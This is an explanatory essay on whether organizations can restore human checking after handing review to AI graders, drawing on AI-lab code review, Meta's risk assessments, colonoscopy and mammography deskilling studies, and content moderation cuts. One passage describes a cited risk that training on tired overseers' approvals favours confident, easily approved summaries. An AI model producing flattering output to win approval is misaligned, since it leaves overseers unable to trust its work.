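# Can organizations restore human oversight after automating it away?

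## What human reviewers did and what has replaced them

Many organizations employ people to check work before it takes effect. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Engineers read a colleague's code before it goes into the product, editors compare a translation with its original, and auditors test a company's accounts. Large language models can now judge the same material, and organizations have given them a growing share of the checking. A model grader is an AI model that judges answers, code, posts or decisions in place of a human reviewer.

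A model grader works at any hour, and each extra case costs little. But it can fail when its supplier replaces the underlying model or new kinds of case arrive, and managers may discover that it has approved the same mistake for months. The organization will then want people to take the work back, and whether they can depends on what has happened to the reviewers in the meantime.

### From reviewer to model grader

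In a hypothetical example of the handover, a software company runs a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. A reviewer with years of experience in billing complaints writes a page of rules: a good answer states the correct refund period, promises nothing the contract excludes, and refers suspected fraud to a person. The reviewer then marks 1,000 real answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Engineers give a language model the rules and 800 of the marked answers, adjust it until its verdicts match the reviewer's, and test it on the other 200. Its verdicts match the reviewer's on 95 percent of the test answers, so the company lets it decide routine cases alone and sends the reviewer only the doubtful ones. After some months, few doubtful cases arrive, and the reviewer moves to another job.

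The 95 percent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If 5 percent of the chatbot's answers are bad, a grader that approved everything would also agree with the reviewer 95 percent of the time while catching no errors. Agreement also measures only how closely the model matches one person's judgments of past answers. The model copies any mistake the reviewer made consistently, and the test can't show whether it would catch kinds of errors that were missing from the original 1,000 answers.

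AI companies have described parts of this sequence in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, includes a chart of successful coding sessions, with success judged by a Claude model. In one Anthropic research project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked a Claude model for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between that suggestion and the researcher's own step. By April 2026, the model's suggestion won 64 percent of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the figure doesn't compare people and models in general.

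### What the reviewer supplied besides verdicts

Each of the billing reviewer's verdicts was also a reference label, a record of the right answer that the company could use to check its grader. If the refund policy changes after the reviewer leaves, the company has no human judgments of answers under the new policy and can compare the grader only with old labels or with another model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could get worse when developers train a system on its users' approvals. Tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to approve. The paper presents this loop as a risk and does not measure it in a working system.

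Reviewers also found errors that no rule covered. A person who reads a hundred billing answers may notice that the chatbot has started to invent discount codes, although the rules mention only refunds, contracts and fraud. Reviewers had to interpret the rules, too. When a customer in a different time zone cancels on the last day of the refund period, somebody has to decide what "last day" means, perhaps after calling the legal department, and then apply the same reading next time.

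Finally, the organization had a person who would answer for the decision. Even people who welcome automated review tend to keep this part. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) has withdrawn earlier advice to read every line of AI-generated code, but still wants a person who "owns the decision" to ship each change. Accountability can also lead people to check more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes that auditors question developers on their own work, cites a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. But an owner who takes the blame for a change they never read still cannot explain what went wrong.

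### How far the AI laboratories have gone

Some of the most detailed figures on replacement come from software development at the AI laboratories. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that entered Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They better reflect the burden on reviewers, since a person or a system has to check them.

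Claude increasingly does the work of human code reviewers at Anthropic. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes the model in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* as the "primary creator and reviewer" of code, while engineers set the direction and own the final approval. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent with the automated reviewer. Human review was evidently thin before it was automated, though some of the changes without comments will have needed none.

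Anthropic also ran the automated reviewer over old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is good evidence that the model finds errors people overlook. It doesn't show whether the model could replace human reviewers, because every bug in the sample had slipped past the company's checks at the time. The bugs that human reviewers had caught never caused an incident, so the analysis couldn't measure how many of them the model would have missed.

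The tool in that product announcement leaves approval to people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was limiting that approval according to risk. A month earlier, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) had reported that Claude wrote roughly 90 percent of the team's code and that nobody on the team kept a complete mental model of the codebase. Large programs were too big for one person to keep in mind long before AI, but each part used to have an author whom colleagues could ask about it.

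Research has moved in the same direction. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved its work. They point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The company uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Over the preceding six months, humans still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But attendance fell at several teams' office hours, where researchers helped one another troubleshoot, and one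 team stopped holding them. OpenAI rightly counts this as removing a bottleneck, but the sessions also helped people learn how the company's systems break.

Some staff at AI companies say openly that they now read little of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

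Some broader evidence supports these individual remarks. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Sean Michael Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. About 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 26 percent were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

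Bodkin and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinion in more than 2,000 open-source code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. Where they detected no AI use, another person still formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. Cleaner code could explain part of the drop, but a manager who tracked only whether a review had taken place would have seen almost none of it.

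### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has automated a kind of review that, unlike code review, has no pass-or-fail tests to catch mistakes. For years its staff assessed whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and a feature could not launch until they approved it. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission had required the privacy reviews (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*).

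In 2025 Meta began to make AI review, rather than human review, the default for risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but the product team decides which ones. According to internal documents, up to 90 percent of risk assessments are automated. Meta was also giving AI a larger part in content moderation.

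Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges their teams partly on how fast they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

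The weakest point of the design seems to be how it routes projects to human review. Human assessors used to see every project, including those whose teams suspected no risk. Now a team that doesn't recognize a new risk won't ask for a human review of it, and the questionnaire records only what the team thought to write down. The audit is then the main chance to find the risk, and it needs people who can still assess projects themselves.

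### What stepping back in requires

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. It describes the capacity for oversight as consisting of expertise and of resources such as human labour and monitoring tools. For an organization that wants to take checking back from a model grader, it helps to split expertise into skill and institutional knowledge, which together with review capacity make three conditions.

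Review capacity is the number of cases the available people can review in a given time. Suppose the billing chatbot now gives 20,000 answers a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours a day, which would require about 167 reviewers at six productive hours each. If five reviewers remain, they can check 600 answers a day, or 3 percent. Automated grading makes the shortfall worse over time because it allows the volume to grow far beyond what the old team handled.

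Skill is the ability to tell a bad case from a good one. The simplest measure is unaided detection, the share of errors that people catch when they cannot see the grader's verdict. Institutional knowledge is what people know about the work that isn't recorded in any rule or software, such as which customers have an old contract with different refund terms, and why. The number of reviewers, their skill and their institutional knowledge do not substitute for one another. An agency can supply 160 temporary reviewers within weeks, and a competitor's best reviewer would be highly skilled, but none of them would know about the old contracts.

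Chan and colleagues describe how automation can erode all three. Companies employ fewer people, and those who stay lose the ground-level understanding they need to spot errors. But the paper also notes that automation can free people's time for oversight, and that AI systems leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Organizations choose whether to spend the freed time on checking, and may forgo oversight they could perform because of cost or negligence.

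### Why a reviewer misses an error

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person an organization keeps in reserve tends to be unready. Operators stay skilled, and aware of what the plant is doing, by running it. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves them the abnormal situations, which are rare and require the most skill. So the better the automation, the less practice operators get and the harder the cases they must handle. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer."

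That phrase covers at least three different problems, which people often confuse. Suppose the billing grader approves an answer that promises a refund the contract excludes, and a human reviewer approves it too. Perhaps the reviewer has not worked through a contract in two years and no longer recognizes the error. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had. Or the reviewer could have found the error but saw the grader's approval and looked no further. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or its silence, without checking. Or a skilled reviewer may have checked the answer without knowing that the contract changed last week, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

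A wrong approval looks the same from outside whether the reviewer deferred to the grader, lost track of events, or lost the skill to judge the case. An organization can tell these causes apart by giving the reviewer similar cases with the grader's verdict hidden. A reviewer who merely deferred will catch the errors, one who lost track of events will catch them after a briefing, and one who lost the skill will still miss them. The causes need different remedies, since more practice will not help a reviewer who was never told about a new contract. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to maintain skill, and a rule that reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's to counter bias. For situation awareness, they suggest interfaces that help people keep up with what a system is doing.

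Some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence of degraded oversight concerns people who probably still had their skills. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is deference, which may be a sensible way to save effort on most days. Other evidence consists of self-reports or early findings, such as a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

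Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that such effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that authorizing an agent's actions as they happen demands much more attention than evaluating the documents a search engine returns. This is a fair reply to the comparison with search engines, but it does not establish how much skill a reviewer loses or how quickly.

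## How reviewing skill fades: radiology and colonoscopy

Some of the few measurements of how much skill reviewers lose come from hospitals, which already count what doctors find when they look for signs of cancer. Medical AI usually marks suspicious spots while a doctor examines the patient or the image, so the doctor still sees every case. By contrast, reviewers get much less practice when a model grader decides routine cases alone.

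### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools analyse the video during the examination and mark suspected polyps on the screen.

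Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement to give doctors time to adjust. This left 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

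Before the endoscopists began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After they had begun using it, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, but the true fall could be quite small or almost twice as large (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.89).

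The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and cancer in six patients before the introduction of AI and eight after it. Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. But in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small growths, so endoscopists who searched less thoroughly would start missing the small growths first.

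### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

A before-and-after comparison picks up everything that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

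The researchers could only partly correct for this. They adjusted for age and sex, since the later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. However, they did not know why 37 percent of patients were examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that the researchers' paper does not make clear whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

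The results with AI are another reason for caution. Endoscopists using the tool found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations. Across 20 randomized trials, such tools had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the Polish doctors had lost only some unaided skill, their detection rate with AI should have exceeded the old 28.4 percent. It was slightly lower, although the difference could be chance. Something may therefore have reduced detection on all days, such as the patients, the schedule, or a change in how doctors searched that the AI only partly offset.

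In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the near-doubling of examinations had left doctors rushed or tired. But the doctors' total workload may have risen far less than the number of examinations, which weakens this objection. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones filled time freed by the suspended screening programme.

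Osmani's other objection seems stronger. Three months is a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The doctors also kept practising, performing almost half of the later examinations without AI. The decline looks more like a change in effort or habit than like forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite a 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might search the same way when the AI is off.

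The study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. Those data would have helped to test this explanation. It matters whether doctors lost skill or made less effort, because a lapse in effort may end as soon as they learn that the tool is gone, while lost skill takes retraining.

Siddique reads the results as a warning about top performers. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 percent, fell by 12.1 points and the next highest fell by 8.4, while the two weaker centres declined less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this pattern, since a centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to do worse in the next three. The fall was also uneven among the endoscopists. The detection rate for the five women went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts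 for about two-thirds of the overall drop in detections. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation", in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors get less practice at spotting them but can focus on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors did anything else better.

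In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also repeated their suggestion that in many trials of AI colonoscopy, doctors in the comparison group may have been using AI on other days. If that made them worse without it, the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. Zhou finds this hard to accept without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI.

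### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

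The table shows the percentage of examinations with a finding. The Polish and Norwegian studies counted different growths, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. In the last column, the Polish results are from AI-free days at centres that still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian results are from the period after the endoscopists had stopped using AI.

| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
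|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, so the study cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced endoscopists had also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Some may have disliked it or paid it little attention, in which case removing it would have had little effect on them.

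Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would help organizations that want to restore human checking. But the Norwegian researchers reported only one average for the whole last phase, in which each endoscopist aimed to perform at least 100 examinations. That average would not show whether detection dipped in the first weeks and then recovered, and those weeks matter most after a sudden failure.

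*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for longer, at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, while half of its examination rooms had AI. It analysed 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the rooms without it. The other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms. Over three years, though, doctors can improve for other reasons, which could mask some loss of skill.

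Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to a more worrying result in the same study. Doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of the examinations without AI but only 0.7 percent of those with it. Henry and East suggested that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres, were too large for AI to much affect whether a doctor saw them. They thought an unmeasured difference between the patients was more likely. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the study's good news, because if patients differed between rooms in unmeasured ways, they may also have differed between years.

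### Radiologists after a period with AI

Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study in radiology, testing a group of radiologists without AI, letting them work with it for months, and then testing them without it again. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases for research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, including their unaided performance after using AI. Of the nine studies the review mainly rests on, only the Polish one measured unaided performance after AI use. Sánchez chose the studies alone, without trying to find every one, and the nine include neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study, so the review may have missed radiology studies too.

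Radiologists used older forms of computer-aided detection in mammography long before the current systems, but research on those tools provides little evidence about whether skill survives years of use. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman on a possible "safety-net effect", in which people search a mammogram less carefully because they expect the computer to help. This effect concerns effort during the task, so it could appear on the first day with a tool and vanish on the first day without it.

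Even studies of deskilling may test people only while they have the AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight trainee radiologists in Brescia, Italy, to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. The trainees scored 50 images alone, 50 with the AI's scores available on request, and 50 with its scores shown from the start. They made smaller errors with the AI. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without the AI to 0.813 when its scores were always shown.

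The researchers call this upskilling, but they did not test whether the trainees scored better alone after a period of using the AI. For an organization that plans to keep people in practice, their most useful finding may be that trainees asked for the AI in 70 percent of cases when they could choose. If a hospital leaves the choice to its staff, they may do little unaided reading.

### What the Swedish mammography trial measured

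A Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Doctors found the rest between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of healthy women in each group.

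This is strong evidence for the AI-supported programme, but neither percentage measures how well a radiologist reads alone after working with AI. The radiologists and the AI achieved the 80.5 percent together, and the 73.8 percent comes from two radiologists reading each mammogram. If a service has moved most of its mammograms to a single reader, switching off the AI would not bring back the second radiologist. Most mammograms would at first have one unaided reader, an arrangement the trial did not test.

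Removing a helpful tool immediately worsens performance, even if every reader is as skilled as before. In a Singapore experiment, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior trainees detected 64.1 percent of cancers with AI and 55.4 percent without it. Consultants detected 70.5 percent with AI and 68.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These gaps reflect only the help the tool gave during the readings, and any deskilling would add to the loss.

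The Swedish trial also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44 percent, Sánchez reports. Most of the cut came from sending about 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group to a single reader, a figure given in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, screening 100 women takes about 110 readings, compared with 200 if every mammogram is read twice.

A lower reading workload can reduce either radiologists' practice or the service's capacity for review, depending on how the service adjusts its staffing. Suppose 20 radiologists screen 100,000 women a year, with two readings per woman, so that each radiologist makes 10,000 readings. After a 44 percent cut, 112,000 readings remain. If the service keeps all 20 radiologists, each makes only 5,600 readings, little more than half as many as before. If it keeps them at 10,000 readings each, it needs only about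 11 radiologists, but each would have to make about 18,000 readings if the AI failed and the service returned to double reading. In both cases, the radiologists may do all their screening with the AI's help unless the service sets aside some mammograms to be read without it.

A service with too few radiologists has the most to gain from this saving and would find it hardest to reverse. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the trial team's view that shortages of health professionals are a particular reason to introduce AI.

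### Whether working with AI improves readers

A tool that points out polyps a doctor has overlooked could also teach the doctor to spot them unaided. Pedersen and colleagues expected this, and the results for their less experienced endoscopists seem at first to confirm it. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was still 36.3 percent after the AI was removed, so they appear to have kept more than half of the gain.

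The improvement mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations. Three endoscopists with low detection rates performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. Adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, or practically no change. The AI helped while it was on, but there is no clear sign that the benefit lasted after it was turned off.

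The Japanese results are more encouraging, since the stronger doctors kept improving in the rooms without AI. *Reply to Henry and East* suggests that these doctors had carried over skills from working with AI. But it acknowledges that learning is hard to separate from the AI's direct effect, because the doctors used both kinds of room throughout the study.

When a tool gives feedback may affect what a doctor learns from it. A doctor who finishes a search and then hears about a missed polyp learns something about how they search. If the tool marks the polyp before the doctor has looked at that spot, the doctor never learns whether they would have found it alone. The colonoscopy tools in these studies mark polyps during the search, so they may be a poor test of what AI could teach.

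### What a hospital would need to record

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and that they schedule periods with the AI switched off. A combined rate can hide a serious loss of unaided skill. If detection with AI rose to 34 percent while unaided detection fell to 22 percent, a hospital that used AI in half of its examinations would still report a combined rate of 28 percent.

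For every examination, the hospital has to record who performed it and whether the AI was on. It should also record the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, since a change in the patients can look like a change in skill. The hospital also needs each doctor's unaided results from before it introduced the AI, because it cannot collect them later. If doctors choose when to switch the AI off, they may do so for easy patients, so the hospital should choose the AI-free days at random in advance.

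Search time helps to interpret a decline in detection. If doctors find less and also finish sooner, they are probably searching less thoroughly. If they take as long as before and still find less, lost skill becomes more likely, provided that the patients are similar. Some systems already record much of this. Norway's colonoscopy registry, which Pedersen and colleagues used, links detection, withdrawal time, bowel cleansing and the reason for the examination to each endoscopist. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that reports detection rates and withdrawal times to individual endoscopists and helps those with low rates. A hospital with such a system mainly needs to start recording whether the AI was on.

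Even with perfect records, an individual doctor's results vary a lot by chance. An endoscopist with a true detection rate of 28 percent can easily record 19 or 37 percent over 100 examinations. One of the experienced Norwegian endoscopists went from 14.3 percent before the AI to 27.7 percent after it, but the second figure comes from only 47 examinations. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before the AI and another 800 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent in one person. Most hospitals will have to pool several doctors' results, which can hide a steep decline in one of them.

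The problem is worse for mammography because cancer is rare. In the Swedish control group, about seven in every 1,000 women had a cancer that radiologists found at screening or missed. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms without AI will see about seven cancers, so one extra miss lowers the measured detection rate by 14 percentage points. Some misses also take up to two years to be discovered.

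A radiology department can get an answer sooner with a test set of old mammograms that have known diagnoses and include many cancers. Radiologists would read the set without AI before the tool arrives, then comparable sets at regular intervals. People tend to try harder when they know they are being tested, so the results show their best performance, while AI-free days show how they perform in ordinary work. If test results hold steady but detection on AI-free days falls, the radiologists probably can still recognize cancers but search for them less carefully.

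## Whether reviewers can be called back: content moderation

A social media platform that switched off its moderation software might have nobody ready to do the work, unlike a hospital that switched off its AI, which would still have its doctors. The software makes most of the moderation decisions, and many of the human reviewers work for outside contractors. In 2020, however, Facebook and YouTube lost much of their human review almost at once and then brought many of the reviewers back.

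### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In March 2020, Facebook (now Meta) sent its reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more on software to judge posts. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that the company had since put many reviewers back to work from home and brought a smaller number into its offices.

The table shows how many pieces of content the company removed or otherwise acted on in each quarter of 2020. The figures come from that report, from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

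| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
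| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Instagram, hate speech | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

Instagram's actions against suicide and self-injury content fell by almost 80 percent and then returned to their old level. Rosen blamed the fall on the shortage of reviewers, who judged most of this material and helped improve the software that finds copies of posts already known to break the rules.

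Facebook's actions against hate speech, by contrast, more than doubled while the reviewers were away. Facebook had expanded its automated detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English. So the effect of losing reviewers varied greatly with how much of the work the software could do alone. But the upgrades came at the same time as the staff losses, so nobody can tell how many hate speech cases the missing reviewers would have added.

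Instagram recovered without the whole workforce. In November Rosen still described review capacity as reduced, and wrote that the company was giving its available reviewers the most sensitive material, including self-injury and child nudity. An organization that can recall only some of its people may therefore be able to restore the most important checks first. But Facebook's detection software also improved between the second and third quarters, and the published figures do not separate its effect from that of the returning reviewers.

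Users also lost most of their chance to appeal. Facebook could not always offer a second review, and Gizmodo found that appeals had dropped to near zero in every category. Users could still register their disagreement, and the company reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. It also restored, without an appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules. Facebook was therefore making more automated decisions just as it lost the people who would normally correct them.

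### Why removal counts can mislead

The number of posts a platform removes may rise because users are breaking the rules more often, because its software has become better at finding violations, or because it is removing harmless posts. A more useful measure is prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of content. In the second quarter of 2020, it did not do so for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity, because it had prioritized removing harmful content over some of its measurements. Its actions against violent content fell by about 40 percent that quarter, and there is no estimate of whether users saw more of it as a result.

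The drop in enforcement against self-injury posts on Facebook is harder to attribute to the absence of reviewers than the drop on Instagram. Facebook acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. At the late-2019 pace, it would have passed 3 million by the end of February, before the company sent the reviewers home. Most of the decline must therefore have had another cause.

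The episode also provides little evidence about lost skill. The reviewers were still employed and had been away for a few months at most, and some had kept working from home. Facebook published no comparison of their accuracy before they left and after they returned. It regained review capacity quickly because it did not have to find or train a new workforce.

### YouTube's extra removals

YouTube, which had about 10,000 human reviewers, also sent many of them home in March 2020. Tubefilter reported that it removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, said machines could not be as precise as people and YouTube had chosen to "err on the side" of protecting users. Moderation software typically gives each video a score for how likely it is to break a rule. Lowering the score required for removal catches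 more violations but also takes down more harmless videos, so part of YouTube's increase reflects a deliberate decision.

MyJoyOnline reported that users appealed around 320,000 of these removals and that YouTube reinstated half of the videos. Both the number of removals and the share of successful appeals were about double the usual level. Users appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals, probably choosing the cases they thought they could win, so the success rate of appeals is not the error rate for all removals. The reinstated videos made up about 1.4 percent of removals, but some users whose videos YouTube had wrongly removed will not have appealed. More than half of the removed videos had never been viewed, which limited the damage.

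YouTube then began bringing back reviewers, whom Mohan considered especially important for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. The published comparison covers only the quarter without them, so it can't show whether accuracy recovered when they returned. It does show that a platform with too few people to review doubtful cases has to choose between leaving up more harmful posts, as seems to have happened with self-injury content on Instagram, and taking down more harmless ones.

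### The cuts of 2026

In 2020 the companies expected their reviewers to return. In 2026, Meta and TikTok are eliminating many of the jobs.

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors over the next few years. The vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget noted in *Meta will move away from human content moderators* that Meta did not disclose how many of its thousands of contract reviewers it would cut. Under the plan, people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

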